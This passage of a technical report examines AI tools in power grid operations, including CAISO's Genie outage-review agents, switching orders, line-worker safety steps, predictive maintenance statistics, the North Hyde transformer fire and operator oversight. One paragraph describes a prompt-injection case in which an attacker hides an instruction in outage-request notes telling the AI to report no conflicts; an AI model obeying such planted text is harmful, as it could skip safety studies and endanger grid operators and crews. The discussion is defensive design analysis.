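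CAISO labels an outage request "forced" if it misses the seven-day notice period, even if nothing has broken. CAISO produces a monthly report to catch owners who resubmit a refused planned outage as a forced one. An AI trained on these outage records could therefore mistake late requests for equipment failures.

### Why the number of schedules grows so fast

Suppose a planner has to choose a start week for each of several jobs. Let *x*ⱼₜ be 1 if job *j* starts in week *t* and 0 otherwise, and let *y*ⱼₜ be 1 in every week that the job is under way. The planner wants to minimise

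Σⱼ Σₜ *g*ⱼₜ *x*ⱼₜ + Σₜ *C*ₜ

subject to

Σₜ *x*ⱼₜ = 1 for every job *j*

*x*ⱼₜ = 0 in any week when the season rules out starting job *j*

Σⱼ *r*ⱼ *y*ⱼₜ ≤ *K*ₜ for every week *t*

Here *g*ⱼₜ is the cost of starting job *j* in week *t*, *r*ⱼ is the number of crews it needs, and *K*ₜ is the number available. *C*ₜ is the cost of the cheapest dispatch that keeps the grid N-1 secure with that week's lines out of service. If no such dispatch exists, the schedule is not allowed.

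The *C*ₜ term makes the problem hard because a planner can't work out the combined effect of two outages by adding their separate effects. With 20 jobs and 52 possible start weeks for each, there are 52²⁰ schedules, or about 2 × 10³⁴, before any constraints apply.

The three-line example shows how quickly constraints can eliminate the options. Each line needs a week of maintenance in the next four weeks, and there is one crew. The secure transfer is 400 megawatts with line A or B out, and 600 megawatts with line C out.

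| Week | Forecast transfer | Lines that could be out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 MW | C |
| 2 | 390 MW | A, B or C |
| 3 | 450 MW | C |
| 4 | 380 MW | A, B or C |

There are 64 ways to assign the three jobs to four weeks. Only 24 remain because the single crew can do one job a week, and N-1 security reduces these to four because A and B have to go in weeks 2 and 4, one in each. If the forecast for week 4 rises to 410 megawatts, no schedule works unless the city generates another 10 megawatts itself. The planner then has to compare the cost of that generation with the cost of postponing a job.

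Outage scheduling suits AI better than five-minute dispatch does, because a good schedule is hard to find but fairly easy to check. Checking a year's schedule might take a few hundred contingency studies to cover each week at several levels of demand, and planners have weeks to run them. An AI that sometimes proposes an insecure schedule is still useful if every proposal goes through those studies. But the studies rely on forecasts made months ahead, and they can't show whether the AI overlooked a much cheaper schedule.

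### Genie at the California ISO

CAISO's best-known AI project, a tool called Genie, mainly reads and sorts requests. Its supplier is Open Access Technology International (OATI), which already provided other software to CAISO. CAISO's chief information officer, Khaled Abdul-Rahman, said in OATI's 2025 launch announcement that operators would test Genie later that year. The stated purpose of the pilot was to find out how much generative AI could speed up a process that involved tables, free text and long reviews.

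The trade publication Latitude Media described the manual process in July 2025. Staff in the transmission, generation and reliability departments read the requests and looked up past outages and operating information in several places. They then entered figures into CAISO's grid software and ran calculations. Engineers also searched the text for keywords, such as mentions of downed lines or transformers, and worked out how each item could affect the grid.

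Latitude Media reported that operators were testing four agents, but it described only three separately. One looks for keywords in requests and their free-text notes, using CAISO's own dictionary of operational terms, and flags possible discrepancies. Another compares each request with past outages by equipment, location and procedure. A third compiles a nightly report for the three departments. Genie could also search hundreds of operating procedures for relevant passages. This search may have been the fourth agent's job, though OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur presented it as an example of the agents working together.

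OATI met more than 200 CAISO staff before building Genie. It trained the models on past outages, internal dictionaries and procedures, then wrote synthetic test cases. Operators tested each agent separately to trace errors to particular tasks. They planned to test the agents in parallel next and to have Genie available in the outage system by December 2025. Synthetic cases are easy to score because the right answers are known, but they cover only the kinds of mistake their writers thought of.

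In *ISO 2025 Year in Review*, CAISO's chief executive, Elliot Mainzer (2025), still called Genie a pilot project. He did not report any results or say whether CAISO had met the December target. In February 2026, DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), the programme for a conference session that OATI sponsored, described Genie as "being developed in collaboration with the California ISO".

Salah Khuhro, a senior vice president at Genie's vendor, OATI, writes that Genie is now in production and that reviewers keep final authority. His *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* summarises a 2026 conference panel at which CAISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan spoke. The agents now have different names. A workflow agent writes the nightly reports, an advisor agent gives cited answers to questions about procedures and past outages, and a recon agent monitors critical outages. Khuhro also lists autonomous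 agents that combine these functions and start work when an event or the central coordinating program triggers them.

According to Khuhro, RC West receives more than 500 generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time. Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. The nightly analysis covers modelling, market effects, past outages and keywords. Khuhro does not mention a power flow or contingency study as part of this analysis, so its speed is not evidence that Genie could replace the engineering studies.

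The first measure of success Latitude Media reported was the time operators spend on reviews. Khuhro gives Genie's processing time but not the staff hours still needed, the number of misread requests, or the number of missed conflicts. At 700 requests a day, misreading one in a thousand would produce about five errors a week. CAISO could measure the error rate by having staff review a random sample of requests without seeing Genie's output, then comparing their results with Genie's.

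Other work discussed on the same panel was at an earlier stage. CAISO was testing AI forecasts of the spare generating capacity in each balancing area against conventional methods, and had not drawn conclusions. Such forecasts would help planners judge when a power plant can be out of service. Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described agents that call conventional power-flow solvers and rerun contingency analysis on the action they recommend. This check is not fully independent if the agent chooses the inputs to the analysis. Anderson also warned that language models invent data categories and sometimes write queries in the wrong language.

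### When software misreads a request

A contingency study tests whatever outage someone enters. If an AI fills in the entry from a written request, it can enter the wrong outage, and the study will then give correct results for an outage nobody requested.

Suppose the owner asks to take line A out on a day when the transfer will be 500 megawatts, and the AI enters line C instead. The study passes, because the limit with C out is 600 megawatts. The limit with A out is 400, so the real outage would leave the grid insecure. The study would reveal the error only if the mistaken outage also broke a limit and someone investigated why.

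A mix-up between A and B is harder to detect. The two lines have the same reactance and rating, so the study gives the same result for either. The grid would be equally secure, but a crew sent to A could find it live while B was out of service. A better check compares the equipment name with the switches in the request. Even CAISO's backup form, *Transmission Outage Request* (2023), has separate entries for the facility and the switches to open or close. If the request names A but its switches isolate B, the software should return the request to the owner.

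Free-text notes can also contain conditions that change the study. Suppose line A will be out during a transfer of 380 megawatts, and the notes include a temporary limit of 350 on line B because of nearby crane work. If line C fails, B has to carry all 380 and is overloaded, but a study that uses B's normal rating of 600 will pass the outage. CAISO has a fixed field for temporary rating changes, but an owner may enter the change in the notes by mistake. An AI that finds it there and alerts a planner is a useful check.

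An AI can also misread when an outage will occur. If it reads "4/5" as May 4 instead of April 5, it will send the outage to a study of the wrong day, and the study will pass if May 4 is quiet. For work that lasts several days, a request can be ambiguous about whether the equipment returns to service between shifts. RC West's system assumes that equipment stays out continuously unless the requester chooses otherwise. If an AI wrongly concludes from a note that a line returns to service each evening, the study of the evening peak will treat the line as in service when it is out.

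An attacker with a contractor's password, for example, could also hide an instruction in the submitted notes telling the AI to report no conflicts. Genie runs entirely in OATI's data centres, which helps keep CAISO's data private, but malicious text could still arrive in an ordinary request. The hidden instruction would not affect a contingency study that uses the fixed fields. However, if the AI decides which requests need a study, the attacker could prevent the study.

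Every request that requires a study should therefore get one, whatever the AI concludes. The agent that reads notes should not be able to approve requests or change the network model. Before the study, software can convert the entry back into a plain sentence, such as "Line A, out continuously from 7 a.m. on April 5 to 5 p.m. on April 9", and ask the owner to confirm it. This would catch many honest mistakes in names and dates, but it would catch a missing condition only if the sentence also listed the conditions.

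AI can still help review requests despite these errors, since people also misread notes when they have hundreds to review. If staff keep doing their usual review, an AI that flags discrepancies can catch some of their mistakes, and its false alarms only take time to check. The risk increases if staff stop reading the requests that the AI doesn't flag.

### AI-written switching orders

After approval, someone writes a switching order, a numbered list of steps for taking the line out of service. Language models seem well suited to writing these orders because they follow standard patterns, although this task scored low in NERC's 2024 survey of AI use.

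Conventional software can check much of an AI's draft. It applies each step to a model of the substation and tests whether the resulting arrangement obeys a few rules:

- A disconnect switch must not open while it is carrying load current.
- A ground must not go on a conductor that is still connected to a source.
- A breaker must not connect a source to a conductor that is still grounded.

An order with 20 steps needs only 20 such tests, so the software can check it in moments. It would reject a draft that opened a disconnect before the breakers had interrupted the current. It should also trace every connection from the line to confirm that the order isolates all possible sources.

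The result depends on the substation model. Suppose a solar farm was connected partway along the line last month, and nobody has added it to the model. The AI writes an order that isolates the two ends, and the checking software finds no other source. The order and the check are both correct according to the model, but the solar farm may keep the line live. A network-wide contingency study wouldn't detect the problem, because it tests whether the rest of the grid can operate without the line.

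Switching can also go wrong when the order is correct. In Arizona in 2011, the written order was sound, but the technician skipped some of its steps.

### From approved outage to safe work

Permission to take a line out of service is different from permission to work on it. The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that operates much of the transmission network in the US Northwest, separates the two in a draft revision of its outage policy. The policy does not replace the agency's accident-prevention manual or its procedure for giving contractors clearance to work.

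On the morning of the April outage, the owner may also need spoken approval from RC West's operator before starting. CAISO's *Notification of revised RC West operating procedures RC0130, RC0310, RC0320, and RC0410* (2026) announced clearer rules on when this applies. The control room then gives the switching instructions to staff at the substations. Whoever receives a spoken instruction repeats it and acts only after the operator confirms that the repetition is right. This catches a misheard switch number, but not a wrong number in the written order.

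In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the worker-safety rules for this work in its standard 1910.269. When a system operator controls the line, the main steps run in this order:

1. One member of the crew takes charge of the clearance and asks the system operator to de-energise a particular section of line.
2. Staff open every switch through which a known source could feed that section. Where the design allows, they make the switches inoperable, for example with locks, and disable any remote or automatic control. They attach tags that prohibit operation and warn that people are at work.
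3. The system operator gives the clearance to the crew member in charge.
4. The crew tests the line with a device designed to detect voltage.
5. The crew installs protective grounds, connecting each cable to earth first and then to the conductor with an insulated tool.

The employer may treat the line as de-energised only after that. OSHA requires the voltage test after the system operator gives clearance, so the control room's assurance that the line is off can't replace the test. The European standard EN 50110 has a similar sequence and adds protection against nearby live parts, because a crew can isolate the right conductor and still touch the one beside it.

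### Why a correct model cannot prove that a conductor is dead

The power flow calculation that supports an outage removes the line from the network model and calculates the effects on the rest of the grid. It doesn't calculate a voltage for the removed line, so even a perfect result shows only that the grid can operate without the line. It is not evidence that the line is de-energized when the crew begins work.

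The outage record is also unreliable evidence that equipment is out of service. Under CAISO's 2020 procedure for RC West, the outage system changes a request's status to "Implemented" based on its scheduled start time. For generators, CAISO's software automatically moves an approved outage to "out" at the scheduled hour. An AI that relied on these labels could treat equipment as out of service before anyone had opened a switch.

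Signals from the switches are better evidence, but they can also be wrong. A disconnect has three blades, one for each phase conductor of the transmission line. The position signal may come from the operating mechanism, which can move fully while a broken linkage leaves one blade closed, so staff should look at all three blades. Even this inspection won't reveal a power source that is missing from the drawings, such as the new solar farm.

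The crew may also be in the wrong place. If the control room has isolated line A and the crew climbs a tower on line B, the model, the switching order and the switch positions can still all be correct. A voltage test on the conductor in front of the crew can reveal the mistake because it doesn't rely on records of which line it is.

A line that is open at both ends can still have a dangerous voltage on it. Current in a neighbouring line creates a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage along the isolated conductor. A rough estimate is

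*E* = *Z* × *I* × *L*

where *Z* is the net coupling per kilometre, *I* is the current in the neighbouring line, and *L* is the distance over which the lines run side by side. With a coupling of 0.02 ohms per kilometre, a current of 1,000 amperes and a distance of 20 kilometres, the induced voltage is 400 volts. That can kill, but it is a tiny fraction of the line's normal 230 kilovolts, so a detector made for high-voltage lines may not respond to it.

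Grounding is therefore necessary even after a test finds no voltage. OSHA requires the grounds to prevent hazardous voltage differences across each worker, so their position matters as well as their connection to earth. The grounds also protect workers if someone closes the wrong breaker after the test. They create a short circuit, and the relays should disconnect the line within a fraction of a second. The grounding cables must be able to carry the fault current until then.

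The voltage test can fail too. A detector with a flat battery stays silent even if the line is live, so crews check the detector on a known live source before and after the test.

An AI could still help in the field, for example by comparing a photograph of a switch's nameplate with the order, or by warning an operator who tries to close a switch with an active tag. But even if the AI predicts that a conductor is dead, the crew must test and ground the conductor.

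When the work is finished, the crew member in charge tells everyone that the clearance is about to end and makes sure they are clear of the line. The crew removes each ground from the conductor before disconnecting its earth end. The crew member in charge then reports to the system operator and releases the clearance. If several crews are working on the line, each must release its own clearance. Staff can then remove the locks and tags, close the disconnects and finally close the breakers.

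This sequence also limits what an AI may assume about the line in an emergency. If the outage request gives an emergency return time of four hours, operators can't use the line to relieve an overload they must clear in 30 minutes. An AI that ignores the return time could propose a corrective action that is safe for the grid but can't happen until the crew has removed its grounds and left the line.

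## AI in deciding which equipment to inspect and repair

An outage request starts when somebody decides that a line or transformer needs work. Utilities own far more equipment than their crews can examine closely in a year. An AI can rank the equipment so that crews go to the worst cases first, but the ranking also determines which equipment nobody will look at.

### Time, condition and prediction

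Under time-based maintenance, crews inspect or service equipment at fixed intervals, whatever its state. Under condition-based maintenance, a measurement triggers the work. Predictive maintenance uses a model to combine many measurements and estimate how likely the equipment is to fail within a given period. A utility can use all three on one transformer, for example by servicing it every five years, replacing a part after a poor oil test result, and scheduling the next service earlier when a model estimates a high risk of failure.

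The table lists the main data. A bushing is the insulated terminal that carries a conductor through the wall of a transformer's tank.

| Data | What it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gas dissolved in transformer oil | Overheating and arcing, which break the oil down into different gases | A sample from the main tank doesn't cover the oil sealed in a bushing |
| Moisture in oil | Insulation that is losing its strength | Sampling a bushing can require an outage |
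| Partial discharge (small sparks across part of the insulation) | Early damage to insulation | The sparks come and go, so a short survey can miss them |
| Infrared images | Hot joints and connections | A bad joint stays cool when it carries little current |
| Drone and phone photographs | Broken insulators, leaning poles | The camera sees only one side |
| Vegetation surveys | The distance from trees to conductors | The line hangs lower when it is hot or heavily loaded |
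| Failure records | Patterns that came before past failures | Equipment replaced early never shows whether it would have failed |

Failure records are often scarce. *Power Transformer Health Index and Life Span Assessment* (2025), a review, points out that transformers run normally most of the time, which leaves few failures to learn from. Transformers also differ in construction, insulation, oil volume, voltage and surroundings, so a model trained on one company's transformers may do badly on another's. This matters most for small utilities, which often buy tools instead of building them, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), an Idaho National Laboratory white paper by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues.

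### From measurements to a priority

One common type of model, logistic regression, calculates the probability of failure *p* from

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a measurement, such as moisture or age, and the weights *b* are set during training to best fit past failures. If a transformer with no warning signs has a 0.5% chance of failing within a year, and high moisture multiplies the odds by eight, the chance rises to about 4% when moisture is high. Neural networks replace the weighted sum with a more complicated function, but they also produce a probability or a score.

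The utility multiplies this probability by the consequence of a failure, usually expressed in money, to get a priority. The figures below are invented.

| Equipment | Chance of failure in a year | Cost of failure | Priority (expected loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformer with high moisture | 4% | $50 million | $2 million |
| Insulator above a dry canyon | 0.1% | $500 million | $500,000 |
| Leaning pole on a farm track | 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 |

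The pole comes last in the priority order even though it is the most likely to fail. The order depends on the numerical value of each probability, so a model that doubled every transformer's probability and halved every insulator's would misdirect the budget even if it ranked the assets within each type perfectly. To check the probabilities, a utility can take 1,000 assets with a predicted annual risk of 2% and see whether about 20 fail within the year, provided crews don't repair them first.

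The consequence of a failure also depends on the state of the grid. If either of a town's two transformers can carry the whole load, nobody loses power when one fails unless the other is out for maintenance. The ranking therefore needs the outage plan and a contingency study as inputs.

### Fifty failures among 10,000 assets

Suppose 50 of a utility's 10,000 assets are about to fail. A model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

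| | About to fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The model classifies 95% of the assets correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% correctly. Recall and precision are more useful measures. Recall is the share of failing assets that the model catches, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 45 out of 543, or about 8%. *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption* (2026), a study of rare-failure detection, recommends examining precision and recall together when sound equipment vastly outnumbers failing equipment. The more familiar ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, and a rate of 5% looks small on that curve even though it produces 498 false alarms.

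A precision of 8% is still useful, because crews visit about 12 flagged assets for each failing one they find, compared with 200 if they chose assets at random. Each visit also shows whether the flag was right, so a false alarm usually leads to one unnecessary inspection.

If the utility treats the 9,457 unflagged assets as safe to defer, it cancels the inspections that would have exposed the model's five misses and discovers them only when the equipment fails. Until then, its records may list all five as healthy, and a model retrained on those records will learn the same mistake.

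### Measuring the misses

To find out how many failures the model misses, the utility has to inspect a random sample of the equipment that the model ranked low. This is expensive because failures are rare, so the sample has to be large. If crews inspect 300 of the 9,457 unflagged assets, there is an 85% chance that the sample contains none of the five misses. Finding no failures in the sample would be weak evidence that the model misses few, because at 95% confidence the unflagged group could still contain about 90 failing assets. In that case, the model would have caught only a third of the failures.

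To show that the model missed no more than ten, crews would have to inspect about 2,250 assets and find no misses. Even if the whole group contained only five misses, a sample that large would probably include one, and the utility would then have to inspect more assets.

A utility can get more out of each inspection by counting milder defects, which are more common than imminent failures, and by adding up several years of results if the model hasn't changed. It can also sample the most important equipment more heavily. The estimated number of misses is then

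Σ 1 / *π*ᵢ

where the sum runs over the defective assets that crews find, and *π*ᵢ is the chance that asset *i* had of being in the sample. If crews inspect half of the unflagged transformers and 5% of the unflagged poles, each defective transformer counts as two misses and each defective pole as 20.

The selection has to be random. If crews pick the poles closest to a road, the result applies only to poles near roads. Inspectors also miss defects. If they find only 80% of them, the utility should divide the estimate by 0.8.

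### What utilities have tried

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), in California, inspected 220,000 poles from the air in 2024, according to its *Three-Year Wildfire Mitigation Plan*. Between 2026 and 2028, it is piloting extra aerial photographs of high-risk equipment, including the wires between poles, halfway through its three-year inspection cycle. The pilot would be a good way to test an AI that analyzes such photographs, because the regular inspections continue and would reveal some of the defects the AI missed.

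PG&E also plans to assess the health of its equipment with machine learning and repair or replace it before it fails. Energy Safety (2026), the state office that approved the plan, notes that PG&E is still reducing a backlog of open work orders. Southern California Edison (SCE) plans to use AI models in its grid inspections over the same three years.

AI inspection can find defects much faster than a utility repairs them. *Smartphone-Based, Field-Deployed AI Inspection System for Power Distribution Infrastructure* (Masabathula, Vanapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks phone photographs for leaning poles, tilted crossarms, nearby vegetation and transformers mounted too close to the ground. In a pilot, staff of a utility in Andhra Pradesh, India, used it along five distribution lines. They identified 1,222 defects and recorded 84 of them, about 7%, as fixed during the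 study. The utility's interruption records did not provide enough evidence that reliability had improved, which is unsurprising with so few repairs.

The pilot also shows some limits of photographs. The team collected 1,148 images to develop the transformer check and rejected 672 because of distortion or because the base of the pole or its platform was not fully visible. The deployed software also rejects poor images, which should make the remaining assessments more reliable. However, the equipment in a rejected photograph is still uninspected, and the utility's records have to list it as such. The software flags a pole that leans more than 10 degrees in the picture, but this can differ from its true angle because a pole that leans towards the camera can look straight.

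None of these figures is a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The 1,222 defects could be nearly all the defects on those five lines or a small fraction of them. To find out, a second team would have to inspect a random sample of the poles without seeing the software's results. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) reports similar doubts about how many defects satellite surveys miss. The United States has 6.3 million miles of distribution lines, so even a low miss rate would leave many defects in place.

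A utility also needs to be able to explain why it deferred work on equipment that later fails. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. To reconstruct a maintenance decision, a utility would need to keep the measurements, the model version and score, and the name of whoever accepted the deferral.

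### The North Hyde fire

Late on March 20, 2025, a transformer caught fire at North Hyde, a 275-kilovolt substation in west London. The official inquiry by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), found that a high-voltage bushing had failed, most likely because moisture had got into it.

The transformer's owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, had evidence of the problem almost seven years earlier. In July 2018, an oil sample from the bushing showed moisture in the most serious category. Under the company's guidance, such a reading indicated "an imminent fault" and meant that the bushing should be replaced. The transformer was supposed to stay out of service until then, or until the company had taken other measures to control the risk. Staff recorded the reading in an online system, but nobody took the required action then or at several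 later opportunities.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | National Grid issues a clearer procedure for oil samples but does not require a check of old results |
| October 2021 | It postpones the transformer's maintenance in favour of higher-risk work |
| October 2022 | A problem on a neighbouring transformer prevents the maintenance |
| From December 2022 | It adds infrared and radio-frequency surveys every three months because the maintenance will be overdue |
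| September 2024 | A defect at another substation means that North Hyde can't be taken out of service |
| December 2024 | The last surveys find no concerns |
| March 20, 2025 | The transformer catches fire, three days before the next surveys are due |

The surveys could not detect moisture, although they might have detected damage it caused. Crews cannot sample the oil in a bushing while the transformer is running. The basic maintenance did not include such a sample, but NESO considered that the outage would have been a chance to take one.

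At 11:21 p.m., relays disconnected the burning transformer. A standby transformer took over and no customer lost power. But the fire damaged the transformer next to it, and 28 minutes later relays disconnected that one. The standby was on the same circuit, so it lost its supply too. The failure cut off 71,655 customers and part of Heathrow Airport's internal network. Heathrow had two other supply points, but its plan for switching to them took 10 to 12 hours, and the airport closed.

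Many AI rankings would have placed this transformer low on the list. National Grid's own end-of-life score for it was 12.7 out of 100, where 100 means due for replacement. The score left out bushings because they are replaceable parts, so a model trained to predict it could have been perfectly accurate and still missed the danger. The estimated consequence of a failure could also have been too low. A standard N-1 study would have correctly shown that losing this one transformer interrupted nobody's supply, but the estimate also needed to include a fire spreading to the next transformer.

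North Hyde also lacked continuous monitoring, which might have detected sparking inside the bushing. National Grid allocated monitors according to factors such as equipment age and past performance, and decided that the site did not qualify. Equipment with a low ranking had again gone without a measurement that could have shown the ranking to be wrong.

The 2018 test had already given the right warning, so better prediction was unnecessary here. A simple program that listed every top-category reading without a completed repair could have caught the omission. An AI's alarms need the same follow-up, with a named person and a deadline for each, and each should stay open until someone repairs the equipment or a new measurement clears it. NESO recommended regular reviews of outstanding issues. Gulf News' *Heathrow power outage was due to equipment issue known for years* reports that the regulator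 Ofgem opened an investigation, and NESO's *North Hyde Review* page says that all of the inquiry's recommendations are being taken forward.

### Whether a prediction can replace a required test

In Britain, the owner of a transformer sets its maintenance policy under general legal duties. North American rules are more specific about faulty protection systems and trees near power lines, both of which have helped to spread blackouts.

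NERC's *Reliability Standard PRC-005-6* sets the longest permitted time between tests of relays and the equipment they depend on. A relay may not need to operate for years until a fault occurs, so ordinary grid operation is poor evidence that it works.

| Equipment | Without monitoring | With the required monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | 6 years | 12 years |
| Communication link between relays | 4 months for a basic check, 6 years for a full one | 12 years |
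| Voltage and current sensors | 12 years | No periodic test |
| Wiring that carries the trip signal | 12 years | No periodic test |
| Trip coil, which releases the breaker | 6 years | 6 years |

Monitoring has a narrow meaning here. To avoid periodic tests of a sensor, for example, the owner must continuously compare its readings with an independent measurement, have an alarm for large errors, and test or monitor the path that carries the alarm. An AI's forecast that a sensor will probably last another five years does not count as monitoring. For a trip coil, monitoring does not extend the interval, and somebody has to verify that the coil can operate the breaker.

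The standard allows longer intervals for components other than batteries if test results support them. An owner groups at least 60 similar components and tests them at the normal intervals until it has results for at least 30. It may then choose a longer interval, as long as no more than 4% of the tested components have failures or defects. Every year it must still test 5% of the group or three components, whichever is greater.

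This comes close to the random audit described earlier, with two weaknesses. One defect among 30 components (3.3%) passes, but the true rate could be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. The procedure also doesn't require the owner to choose the yearly sample at random. If an AI chose the components it considered healthiest, the results would make the group look healthier than it is. An AI could safely add components to the sample, but it shouldn't choose all of them.

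These rules are unlikely to change soon. A draft successor, PRC-005-7, won only 35% support in a ballot and had made no further progress by July 2026, according to *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026). A NERC working group is preparing a short paper on AI in protection systems.

NERC's *FAC-003-5 Transmission Vegetation Management* covers trees near overhead lines of 200 kilovolts or more and near some important lower-voltage lines. Owners must inspect each of these lines at least once every calendar year, with no more than 18 months between inspections, and complete their yearly plan of vegetation work. When they confirm that a tree could cause a fault at any moment, they must tell the control room without deliberate delay. Since 2020, violations of FAC-003 have drawn the highest average penalty of any NERC standard outside cyber security, according to ReliabilityFirst's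 *Enforcement Explained*.

A utility could reasonably argue that it has inspected a line if an AI examines this year's drone images of the whole route. A forecast of slow vegetation growth based on last year's images would not count, because nobody would have examined the line this year. The software would also have to calculate clearance from the line's lowest possible position, not its height on the day of the survey. An AI is freer to recommend extra inspections. ReliabilityFirst's *Preparing for an early spring* notes that many owners already inspect twice a year. An AI could help them choose where a third inspection is worthwhile.

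PRC-005 covers the relays that protect a transformer, but not the insulation in its bushings. For equipment the standard doesn't cover, a utility may be free to replace inspections with predictions, so the safety case has to set limits on doing so.

### The case for fewer inspections

Maintaining equipment at fixed intervals takes crews' time and creates risks. An intrusive inspection takes equipment out of service, which weakens the grid, and workers sometimes leave the equipment in worse condition than they found it. A mistake during the work can also start a blackout, as one did in Arizona in 2011. On a fixed schedule, crews spend as much effort on a new transformer as on a failing one.

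An inspection is worthwhile if

(*p* × *d* − *q*) × *C* > *K*

where *p* is the chance that the equipment would otherwise fail, *d* is the chance that the inspection leads to a repair in time, and *q* is the chance that the inspection itself causes a failure. *C* is the cost of a failure and *K* is the cost of the inspection. At North Hyde, *d* was zero for the 2018 oil test because nobody acted on the result.

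Suppose one in every 1,000 intrusive inspections causes a failure. In the example of 10,000 assets, inspecting the 543 flagged ones would cause about 0.5 failures and could prevent 45. Inspecting the other 9,457 would cause about nine failures and prevent five at most. Inspecting the unflagged assets as well would therefore do more harm than good, which is a strong argument for using the model to set inspection intervals.

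But the argument depends on the model missing only five failures. If it had missed 50, inspecting the unflagged assets could prevent up to 50 failures while causing nine, and deferring those inspections would be a serious mistake. The utility can't tell how many the model missed without inspecting some of the unflagged assets. Photographs and infrared surveys rarely cause failures, so they can continue across the whole group, but North Hyde's surveys could not detect the moisture. To find such defects, crews still have to open up or sample a random selection of the equipment.

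A utility could therefore let the AI move any inspection earlier, but postpone one only up to a maximum interval based on the results of random inspections. A measurement beyond its safe limit, like the 2018 moisture reading, should override the AI's score, however low the predicted risk.

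## What a human operator can and cannot check

In the control room, an operator usually has the job of approving or rejecting what an AI proposes. A company can count that approval as evidence that a plan is safe only if the operator would have rejected a bad plan.

Take 10,000 plans, of which 100 are unsafe. An operator who rejects 5% of them at random looks vigilant, but stops only five unsafe plans along with 495 safe ones, so 1% of the approved plans are still unsafe. An operator who rejects the same 495 safe plans but stops 80 of the unsafe ones reduces that share to about 0.2%. In general, if a share *p* of plans is unsafe and the operator rejects a share *d* of the unsafe plans and *f* of the safe ones, the unsafe share after approval is

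*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

This is lower than *p* only when *d* is greater than *f*. The number of rejections reveals neither value.

Approval also adds less when the operator and the physics check catch the same errors. Suppose the check stops 90 of 100 unsafe plans, and the other ten get through because the network model shows the wrong line in service. An operator who looks at a display of the same model may approve all ten and so add nothing to the check, even if that operator could catch 80% of unsafe plans when working alone.

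### What it takes to refuse a plan

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly. For a grid operator, this means having enough time, information from outside the AI, the skill to judge it, and the authority to refuse.

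Time is the first limit on what an operator can check. With a new dispatch plan every five minutes, an operator on a 12-hour shift would receive 144 plans. Spending two minutes on each would take almost five hours, on top of the operator's other work. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating.

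The way operators work now shows that they need outside information. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight operators over two half-shifts in one of TenneT's regional control rooms. The operators moved constantly between live measurements, load forecasts, market prices, weather radar, maintenance schedules and the telephone, looking for evidence for or against their idea of what was happening.

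In one case, an operator saw the loading on part of the network rise to 110% and opened the forecast, which showed no congestion (a flow close to or above a limit). When the loading reached 120%, the operator devised two ways to reroute the power and tested them with contingency studies, but neither solved the problem adequately. GridOptions, TenneT's AI tool, takes its data from the same forecasting software, so it would probably have shown no congestion either. The operator found the forecast error by comparing the forecast with live measurements.

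These comparisons take skill as well as data. Koster found that the forecasts ran only every one to three hours and did not explain why a problem would occur, so operators had to work out the cause themselves, which they did in quiet periods. During a congestion event, when they would be most tempted to accept an AI's advice without checking it, they sometimes watched only the main loading display.

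An operator's authority depends on the state of the grid. When TenneT's grid is in the normal state, operators watch the system and can postpone maintenance. In the alert state, they can ask power companies to reduce output and pay those that refuse. They can order a company to change a plant's output without its consent only in an emergency or a blackout. An operator who rejects an AI's switching plan may therefore need a power company's agreement to carry out the alternative, and the grid stays at risk during the negotiation. The authority to reject the AI's plan is of little use unless operators have another plan they can carry out in time.

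### One recommendation or several

Suppose the forecast for the three-line example shows a transfer of 950 megawatts at 6 p.m. tomorrow, 50 megawatts above the secure limit. An AI could issue an alert with a single recommendation to run the city's generators 50 megawatts higher and a button to approve it. Or it could show the operator several options with their effects. The costs below are invented.

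| Option | Load on line B if line A fails | Extra cost per hour | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 633 MW (106% of rating) | None | Line A stays in service |
| City generators produce 50 MW more | 600 MW (100%) | $2,000 | The generators reach that output by 6 p.m. |
| City generators produce 100 MW more | 567 MW (94%) | $4,000 | The generators reach that output by 6 p.m. |
| A factory uses 50 MW less | 600 MW (100%) | $5,000 | The factory agrees |

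An operator who knows that a city generator had trouble starting this morning can choose the factory option instead. If the system offered only one recommendation, the operator would have to reject it and design an alternative. The table also shows that the cheapest option leaves no margin, which an operator could not see from an approval button alone.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025) argues that showing people evidence for and against several options makes them less likely to follow an AI blindly or ignore it. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not report an experiment comparing this design with a single recommendation.

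Offering several options also does not protect against an error they all share. If the model wrongly shows line A in service, every option in the table is unsafe. Comparing the four options may make the operator more confident, even though it does not test the model.

### GridOptions in TenneT's control room

GridOptions was one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission operator's control room. It looks for ways to relieve congestion by rearranging connections inside substations. For example, an operator can open a busbar coupler, the switch that joins two busbars, to redirect power without paying any generator to change its output.

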